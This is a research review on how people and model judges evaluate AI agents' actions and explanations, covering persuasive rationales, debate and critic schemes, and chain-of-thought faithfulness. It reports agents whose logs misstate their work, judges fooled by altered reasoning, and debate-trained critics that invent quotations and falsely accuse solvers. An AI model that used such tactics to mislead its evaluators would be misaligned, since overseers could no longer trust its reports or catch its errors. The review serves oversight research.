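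Evaluators of agents can't fully copy this arrangement. The fact-checker's verdict was easy to hide, but an agent reveals that it thinks an action is worth taking by proposing it. The nearest equivalent is to show the evaluator the action, its stated purpose and the facts that can be checked, but not the agent's argument. In the nightly data job, the evaluator would see the current memory limit and the result of the trial run, but not a paragraph on why the change is safe and standard practice.

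When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. Unaided accuracy over the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The AI's complete output, which included verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy. People who had learned to find good sources themselves presumably gained little from the AI's selection but could still be misled by its conclusions.

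Before that, evidence had made the system as a whole more accurate. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdicts where it was confident and had several people vote on each of the remaining sentences. Accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% with help from unaided people, and 91.3% when those people were given evidence. Some of the people given evidence had taken part before, so practice may account for part of the gain.

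### Judging unsafe plans and deceptive answers

Fact-checking is a fairly easy test, because the web contains independent evidence about most of the sentences. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used material closer to what an evaluator of agents would see. They collected 3,957 items from eight sets, including plans by agents that might be unsafe, conversations in which a model might be lying, and questions about culture and bias. They had 416 people judge the items and took the most common answer among three people as the committee's answer.

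They tried two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model gave up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale and none marked as preferred. In the other, Gemini broke the question into subtasks, suggested answers where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person.

| Help | Committee accuracy overall | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
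| Candidate answers with rationales | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks with suggested answers | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

When the model was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and by 11.5 points with the subtasks. Average accuracy therefore barely changed, and even rose slightly with the subtasks, although committees caught far fewer of the model's mistakes.

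People are in the system to catch Sonnet's errors. Without help, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to believe could have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. When the committee saw the candidate answers, it could correct Sonnet on only about 7% of items.

Committees without help correctly judged 89.7% of the agents' detailed unsafe plans. That fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. The help made people more likely to call plans safe, including unsafe ones.

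People who were offered several rationales rarely noticed when one supported a better answer than the model's top answer. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the lying test and 16% on a test about values. The subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini had already filled in 96% of them on the culture questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

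The study can't isolate the effect of an explanation, because both kinds of help also included the model's answers, and people may have copied the answer and ignored the rationale. Shi and colleagues also describe the comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Neither assistant could search the web, which may be why the candidate answers cut accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. It is still hard to dismiss a fall in accuracy of about 15 points where the model was wrong, because it occurred with two different models and two different kinds of help.

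### Checking what an agent did

When an agent finishes a task, the explanation is usually a record of its steps, and most of that record doesn't help an evaluator check the work. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 recordings of agents doing tasks on websites. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but a person needed only about three of them to verify the answer. The rest were home pages, abandoned searches and failed clicks.

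The tool HANSEL picks out the web pages that the agent's answer depended on and reopens them as the agent left them, with the filters and search terms still in place. In one task, the agent looked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a neighbouring city. A person who sees the live page can notice the wrong location and correct it there.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for four and ordinary source links for the other four. They could see the agent's list of steps in both cases, so the study compares two forms of evidence and doesn't test what happens without any. With HANSEL, people ended up with the correct answer in 96.4% of cases where the agent was right and 67.9% where it was wrong, compared with 89.3% and 60.7% with links. Each difference is two answers out of 28, and the overall difference wasn't statistically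 significant. HANSEL clearly saved time, about 37 seconds on tasks that people got right.

It also made people more confident, averaging 6.05 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.82. The tool may have given them better grounds for confidence, but the accuracy figures can't show that. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

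*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, of 12 people each, in which participants sometimes trusted an agent's account of its work when the work was wrong. The agent, from Microsoft, operates a web browser and describes each step as it goes. In the first study, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, although the browser showed only two. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said they did so because the agent's process was reasonable.

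The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. They found the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which they also liked best. This fits the distinction between an action and its purpose, since people can compare the list with what they asked for, while the flowchart mainly shows that the agent worked in a sensible order.

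In the last study, people found errors faster with an interface built around requirements and assumptions than with the original display, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Accuracy improved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which the researchers didn't consider meaningful. People who missed an error with the new interface were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the original display. A modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected with 12 participants, but the results give no reason to assume one.

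Reviewers' confidence is a poor indicator of their accuracy, even apart from explanations. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a plausible defect that no test revealed. People readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed these hidden defects while feeling very sure of the result. A developer who judges an explanation by how confident reviewers feel will probably overrate it.

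### Model judges

Language models now do much of the scoring, and stated reasoning can mislead them too. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised model judges' rate of false positives (failed tasks counted as successes) by up to 90%. That figure appears to be relative to the original rate.

The judges had the evidence they needed, because they also received screenshots of what the agent had done. Telling them to base the decision on the task, the actions and the screenshots, and not to trust the agent's reasoning, only partly helped. For GPT-4o, the increase in false positives shrank from 27 percentage points to 18, and for the smaller reasoning model o4-mini from 7.5 to 3. When judges became harder to mislead, they often also recognised fewer of the tasks that the agent had completed.

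These results concern misleading reasoning, and don't measure whether an honest explanation would have made the judges more accurate than none. They are consistent with Anthropic's experience that its reviewer did worse on overreaching actions when it could read the agent's messages. They also show that a judge may not use the evidence it is given. A stricter procedure would require the judge to name the screenshot or log entry that supports each claim, and to disregard any claim without one. *Gaming the Judge* calls for judges that verify an agent's claims this way.

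### How far a convincing case can be trusted

An evaluator who can't check a justification may still find it convincing. When a person wrote it, its persuasiveness is sometimes a reasonable guide to its quality, because people who don't understand a subject usually struggle to argue about it well. Language models have weakened this connection between understanding and persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems now persuade people more effectively than expert humans do in written conversations.

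Persuading someone in conversation differs from justifying an action to an evaluator, but the result still limits how much weight an evaluator should give to being convinced. If a model can argue better than human experts, an evaluator can learn from a strong case that the model is skilled at argument, but may learn little about the action. Developers can make this problem worse by training models to say whatever evaluators find convincing.

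### Where explanations helped

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The baseline is no help, except in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which compared live pages against source links.

| Study | What the evaluator saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | +13.6 | −3.8 |
| Palod and colleagues | Chain of thought | +14.6 | +0.2 |
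| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the chain of thought | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Jain and colleagues | The same with reasoning and verdicts | about +15 | significantly lower |
| Shi and colleagues | Candidate answers with rationales | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks with suggested answers | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Live pages the agent relied on | +7.1 | +7.1 |

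Every form of help in the table raised accuracy when the AI was right, so readers can't use that column to tell a good explanation from a persuasive one. In the last column, accuracy clearly fell only when people saw the AI's answer along with its reasons. No form of help clearly made people better at detecting mistakes, since the gains in that column are small enough to be due to chance.

Explanations helped most when they contained something evaluators could check for themselves, such as a quotation or a live page, and would not have found as easily alone. The second condition matters because the same quotations stopped helping once people got better at the task. Explanations of opaque actions are more likely to meet this second condition, since the evaluator by definition lacks something the agent has.

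Evaluators may also be more accurate if they make an initial judgment before reading the agent's argument. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing this for safety judgments. Evaluators can't form a useful first opinion of a completely opaque action, but they can read its purpose, check the factual claims and settle on a provisional score before they read the argument. If the argument then raises the score, they should be able to name the new fact that raised it. The physics argument for the particle accelerator contains no fact that its readers can check, so it should not change their score.

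## Adding a critic who argues against the action

An agent that justifies its own action has no reason to mention the action's drawbacks. In the nightly data job, it could truthfully say that confirming saves before they reach the disk is faster, without mentioning that a power cut could lose those saves. The evaluator could ask about drawbacks, but may not understand the setting well enough to ask the right question. Christiano told Dai that evaluators sometimes need a hint about why an action is bad. A second agent, the critic, could supply that hint if training rewards it for doing so.

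Evaluators can't rely on true claims being more convincing than false ones. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people equally well of true and false claims when those people had little confidence in their own answers. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth, and evaluators rarely have that confidence about an action they don't understand.

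### Judging an action after hearing both sides

In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, Christiano considered defining an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. He thought a definition based on what the person would conclude after long, idealised reflection was useful in theory, but the explanation-based definition was much easier to act on because AI systems could write the explanations.

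Training would reward those systems for being compelling rather than honest or helpful. The definition therefore works only if people can tell good actions from bad ones when every explanation is as persuasive as possible. Christiano thought such explanations would have to teach the listener unfamiliar concepts and cover the alternatives and the evidence against the action. Several agents could write them, and different parts could serve different goals. He didn't know whether such explanations were possible even in principle, since a system might reach conclusions that it couldn't convincingly justify.

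Christiano proposed testing the idea on people. In the test, experts advise a user who barely understands their field. For example, physicists might help an undergraduate predict the result of a new experiment. The experts don't care about the user or the truth, and the user has little time and can influence them only by choosing what to reward. In the simplest version, one expert makes a recommendation, another argues against it, and the user rewards whichever is more persuasive. This succeeds if the user decides nearly as well as the experts would if they cared. Christiano thought a few experts, an ignorant user, a hard question and two to eight hours would be enough for a first attempt.

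A good result would show that people can evaluate such explanations, but it would not show that AI systems can produce them. Human experts may also argue fairly out of habit, or be bad at deception. Christiano worried more about how alien an AI's thinking might be than about how far its abilities might exceed the user's.

### Alice and Bob

Christiano also added a critic to his imitation scheme, described in Arbital. Alice proposes an action and justifies it, Bob criticises the justification, and the two argue informally without anyone declaring a winner. Sometimes a human takes one of the roles while an AI plays the other, and a distinguisher reads the transcript and guesses which players were human. Training teaches both AIs to behave as a person would in their place. If a person playing Bob would accept that the larger memory setting is harmless, the distinguisher can recognise an AI that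 objects anyway.

Winning can still matter indirectly. If humans playing Bob win 80% of their arguments and the AI wins 40%, the distinguisher will treat a win as a sign of a human, and the AI will learn to argue more effectively. Bob takes part only in training. In normal use, the agent stops once Alice proposes an action, so Bob doesn't add to running costs but also can't stop a bad action. An evaluator who screens actions before they run would need to keep Bob in use.

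In an earlier version, a reviewer looks for the part of the proposal most likely to be wrong, and a human evaluator decides only whether that part is a problem. This reduces the evaluator's work. In the data job, instead of searching for everything the faster setting might give up, the evaluator could check the manual only to see whether a power cut would lose data the database had reported as saved.

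*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a formal game for judging "a question or proposed action". Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The paper draws an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks one agent's proof can settle problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably much larger. The debaters can keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge has only one small step to check.

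A critic is most useful for actions that can be quickly proved bad but not quickly proved good. For the plagiarised picture, a critic that has seen the original can show it to the judge, who can compare the two. But a critic can't help if it has no way to find the flaw. In the second hash example, a critic that sees only the agent's string can't show that the string isn't random, because the critic, like the evaluator, can't reverse the function.

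### One adviser or two

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran something close to Christiano's test in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story they hadn't read. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters long. In a debate, two people who could read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short, verified quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Most participants were undergraduates from New York University's debating team.

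In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as advisers on the same kind of question. In the main test, the adviser model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one.

| Advisers | Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
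| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate between GPT-4 debaters did not help judges in 2023, apparently because GPT-4 argued badly. It repeated quotations, and judges found its wrong answers easier to detect than its right ones. Dishonest human advisers working alone fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the judge's errors with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the judge's errors in human debates, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly.

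In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. This is the best argument for adding a critic. In the same experiments, letting human judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy.

The setup of both experiments favoured debate in two ways. First, the lone adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, whereas an agent usually proposes what it expects to score well. Second, the judge's only disadvantage was not having read the story, which verified quotations could partly make up for. Khan and colleagues expected debate to fail without such quotations, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

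In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helped without these advantages. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the comparison with a judge working alone matters more. Where the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did even better when they read the article themselves. When the judge had the same information as the advisers but less skill, debate helped a little or not at all. An evaluator who can read the evidence should therefore do so before asking two agents to argue about it.

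Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to an agent justifying its own action. Without an opponent, the adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices but also doubted somewhat more of the right ones.

### Proposers and critics

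Two later studies tested debate on questions where judges might already hold false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that both human and AI judges assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technical topics and had about half the judges start with a false belief. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Since there were only two options, judges who dropped their false beliefs and guessed would have reached 50%, so they may have learned little from the debates about which answer was right. A weighted vote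 among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has the set-up closest to scoring an agent's action. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem, so the proposer and critic have no hidden evidence to reveal. In the comparison condition, the proposer also picks its own answer, but there is no critic.

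Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is accurate 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never recognises a wrong answer. The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

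| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
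| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. Explanations alone failed to improve this kind of accuracy. In those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the two sides had said. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation of when a critic helps as a hypothesis, because they tested only five pairings. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when they used a simpler prompt.

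Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds in the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Replacing the critic with a second proposer that argued for its own answer didn't produce the same gain on the programming problems. An evaluator could therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critique of each action, which takes much less work than a full debate. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

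### False alarms

Critics also report faults that don't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. But the models also invented bugs, which could lead a person to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

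False alarms do more harm when bad actions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 proposed actions are bad, and the critic objects to 40 of these and to 95 of the 950 good ones. An evaluator who accepts every objection refuses 135 actions, 95 of them good. If the evaluator can check the objections, and upholds 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones, they refuse 36 bad actions and only 19 good ones.

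Even an objection that the evaluator can't check carries some information. For example, suppose an action is good with probability 0.95 before the critic speaks, 0.70 if the critic objects and 0.99 if it doesn't. By the expected-value rule for unexplained actions, the evaluator should refuse an action the critic objects to if the possible loss is more than about 2.4 times the possible gain. Without a critic, the loss would have to be more than 19 times the gain. An objection is evidence against an action only as long as the critic objects to bad actions more often than to good ones.

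Rewarding the critic for winning can destroy that difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to play both the solver of mathematics problems and its critic, with a weaker model as judge. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

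Without a limit on length, the critic won almost every argument by writing so much that the judge sided with it. A limit of 150 words or fewer largely prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an automatic answer checker. Letting the solver reply to the criticism helped the weakened judge further.

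In Christiano's game, Bob has less reason to object to everything, because he has to argue as a person would. But he may also miss faults that no person would notice, whereas a critic rewarded for winning has a reason to look for them.

### Shared blind spots and disputes the evaluator can't settle

A critic that resembles the agent may make the same mistakes. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers rather than by inventing objections. Suppose that 10% of an agent's actions are bad. If a critic independently misses 30% of those bad actions, 3% of all the agent's actions are bad and go unchallenged. A copy of the agent that shares most of its misunderstandings might miss 80% of the bad actions, which would raise the unchallenged share to 8% of all actions.

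Using a different model as the critic could reduce this overlap. However, when Kenton and colleagues used fixed outside models as critics during training, the results were no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse. The critic seemed to need to learn alongside the solver. Even two very different models may also lack the same fact about the principal. If neither knows that the retailer has a legal duty to keep its audit log, they could argue about whether 50 minutes is worth saving and never mention the duty.

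The critic may also detect that an action is bad but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by using the answer key to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when rewarded only for that. They suspected that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic for the critic to learn from.

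In a long argument, a dishonest agent can hide a flaw where neither the critic nor the judge can find it. Suppose the particle accelerator's physics argument has 200 steps and one of them is wrong. The critic has good reason to think the design is unsafe but can't tell which step fails, so it can honestly say only that each step is probably fine. If the judge checks one step at random, that step has a 99.5% chance of being correct. The judge would then have trouble telling the critic's honest doubts about a bad argument from ordinary caution about a sound one.

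Michael and colleagues expected some debates to end in stalemate because the best arguments on both sides would be too complex for the judge. They hoped the judge would then stay uncertain rather than become confident in a wrong answer. But when their own judges were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

The evaluator still has to score the disputed action. If unresolved disputes lead to low scores, a critic can block any action with an objection that nobody can check, and the principal loses good actions that are hard to explain. If they lead to high scores, the agent gains by moving the argument to questions the evaluator can't follow. The evaluator can limit both problems by requiring each side to say what observation would settle the dispute, and giving less weight to a side that can't. For the faster database setting, someone could cut the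 power to a test copy and see whether any saved data disappears. There may be no such test for the accelerator until someone has built it.

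## Whether the stated reason is the real one

A justification can be a good reason for an action without being the reason the agent took it. In the nightly data job, the technician's trial supported the agent's argument for a higher memory limit, but the agent may have copied the setting from an online forum and worked out the argument afterwards.

The agent's real reason for that change hardly matters, because the trial results hold no matter what led the agent to the idea. An evaluator who can check everything relevant about an action can score it on the quality of its justification alone.

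The real reason matters more when part of the action goes unchecked. Suppose an agent says it wants to add a software library to a payment system because the library fixes a rounding error. A test confirms the fix, but nobody will read the library's 30,000 lines of code. Say one such library in a thousand contains something harmful. If the evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent chose this library for a harmful feature in the unread code, the risk rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Testing the rounding fix again can't lower that risk, because the library would pass whether or not it contained something harmful.

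The real reason also matters when the score is supposed to predict later behaviour. An agent that aims to have the reports ready by 6.30 and an agent that aims to cut running time regardless of the consequences might both propose the memory change and cite the deadline. Training strengthens whatever produced a high-scoring action, so in the second agent it would strengthen an aim that could lead it to switch off the audit log next month.

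### How people misreport their reasons

Christiano's proposal models the agent's reasons on human ones, but people often give reasons that did not drive what they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

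Anyone who inspected the stockings could have refuted a claim that one pair was better made. In another of their experiments, checking the stated reason would not have shown whether it was the real one. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it, which may well be true, and almost never mentioned the word pairs. By these averages, about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may be the real reason for some of them, but nobody can tell which ones.

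Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause, not by observing their own reasoning. If so, their explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. In one test, 86% of readers said that a description of a messy crib increased the emotional impact of an extract from a novel, although removing it made no detectable difference. People who had read the extract without the description predicted much the same effect, so the readers seemed to know no more than they did about what had affected them.

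The researchers admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who take the stocking experiment as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misidentify what introspection is about.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further and asked people to explain choices they had not made. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each, with two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to decide. After six of the choices, the experimenter showed them a photograph as the one they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In three of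 those six, the experimenter had used sleight of hand to swap in the face they had rejected.

People detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a later study, reports that participants pointed out 13%. When people missed a swap, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. Independent raters found these reasons as emotional, detailed and certain as reasons for real choices.

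*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), a follow-up with 80 people, compared the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones and found very few differences. An evaluator who read only the explanations would have had little basis for telling the two kinds apart. However, people may notice swaps without reporting them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents measurements of participants' pupils as evidence that they do.

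The effect extends beyond snap judgments about faces to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people a survey of moral opinions and then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of their original view. Participants missed about 31% of reversals even when their original ratings were at the extreme ends of the scale.

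Experts' reasons may still be useful despite these experiments. A Go player who works out a ladder before placing a stone has a noticeable and plausible cause to report, so by Nisbett and Wilson's account the report should often be accurate. A player who moves on instinct and is then asked for a reason is more like the people in the shop. An agent trained on both kinds of reason can learn to give a plausible one whatever caused its action, just as the Frogger program gave human-sounding reasons that were not the real reasons for its moves.

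### Planting a cue

An explanation is faithful if it states the considerations that produced the action. Researchers can't observe those considerations directly in a language model, so they usually introduce one themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes to B, the cue influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the professor. The model's faithfulness score is the share of influenced answers whose explanations mention the cue.

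Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, mention such cues significantly more often than other models. They suspect that rewarding models by fixed rules encourages this, but they lacked the technical documentation to confirm it.

A model's score on one such test may not carry over to another. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier finding that faithfulness depends on how the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning interact, rather than on the model alone.

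The test is also becoming less informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that it works only on models that a planted cue can mislead, and that newer models are misled less often. If a model ignores the cue, researchers have nothing to measure, but the model may still misreport other influences on its answers.

### Asking ordinary questions both ways

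Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding anything to the prompts to induce it. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and asked each question ten times. A model that follows its stated reasoning should answer yes to one and no to the other.

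In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In a larger sample, it answered no to the river question 198 times out of 200 and to the salt flat question 126 times out of 200. Each argument looks acceptable alone, so an evaluator who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a problem.

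A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short chain of thought. A much longer chain of thought raised Claude's rate slightly, because invented grounds for an answer sometimes replaced its earlier statements that it lacked information.

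These low rates are encouraging, but they don't show how often explanations are unfaithful in general. The test detects one kind of bias, on short factual questions, and only when the bias is strong enough to produce contradictory answers. The researchers also accept that some contradictions may have a cause other than bias, since rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. But they found that they could partly detect the leaning towards yes or no inside the models before any reasoning began.

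### Predicting behaviour from the explanation

A more general test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if a model's main stated reason for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, an observer should expect a different diagnosis for a much younger but otherwise identical patient.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, drawn mostly from real data on patients, employees and bank customers. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. A separate predictor model saw the tested model's answer to one case and guessed its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated:

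gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from explanations is the improvement in a predictor's accuracy divided by the most it could have improved. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The gain is zero if the explanations are useless and negative if they are misleading.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to about 37%. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers measured a gain of 36% and estimated that perfect knowledge of its usual answers would give a gain of only 78%.

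Although explanations helped on average, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Gains from explanations were lowest on these dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes diagnoses, at 42.8%. Evaluators should therefore be most careful with stated principles when the agent is making a moral choice.

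Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanation was better than an outsider's by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed the equivalent comparison for people, reasoning that if observers who know only the situation can explain a choice as well as the person who made it, the person's report needs no inside knowledge.

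| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations helped predictors more than an outsider's did in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the outsider's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of what the predictors learned was apparently what any competent model would say in defence of the same answer.

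An evaluator can run the same kind of test on an agent's proposal. Lumbroso suggests a version for single decisions, in which a second reader predicts from the record what the agent would choose in changed circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for real causes. One model identifies something odd in another model's answers, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the oddity recurs.

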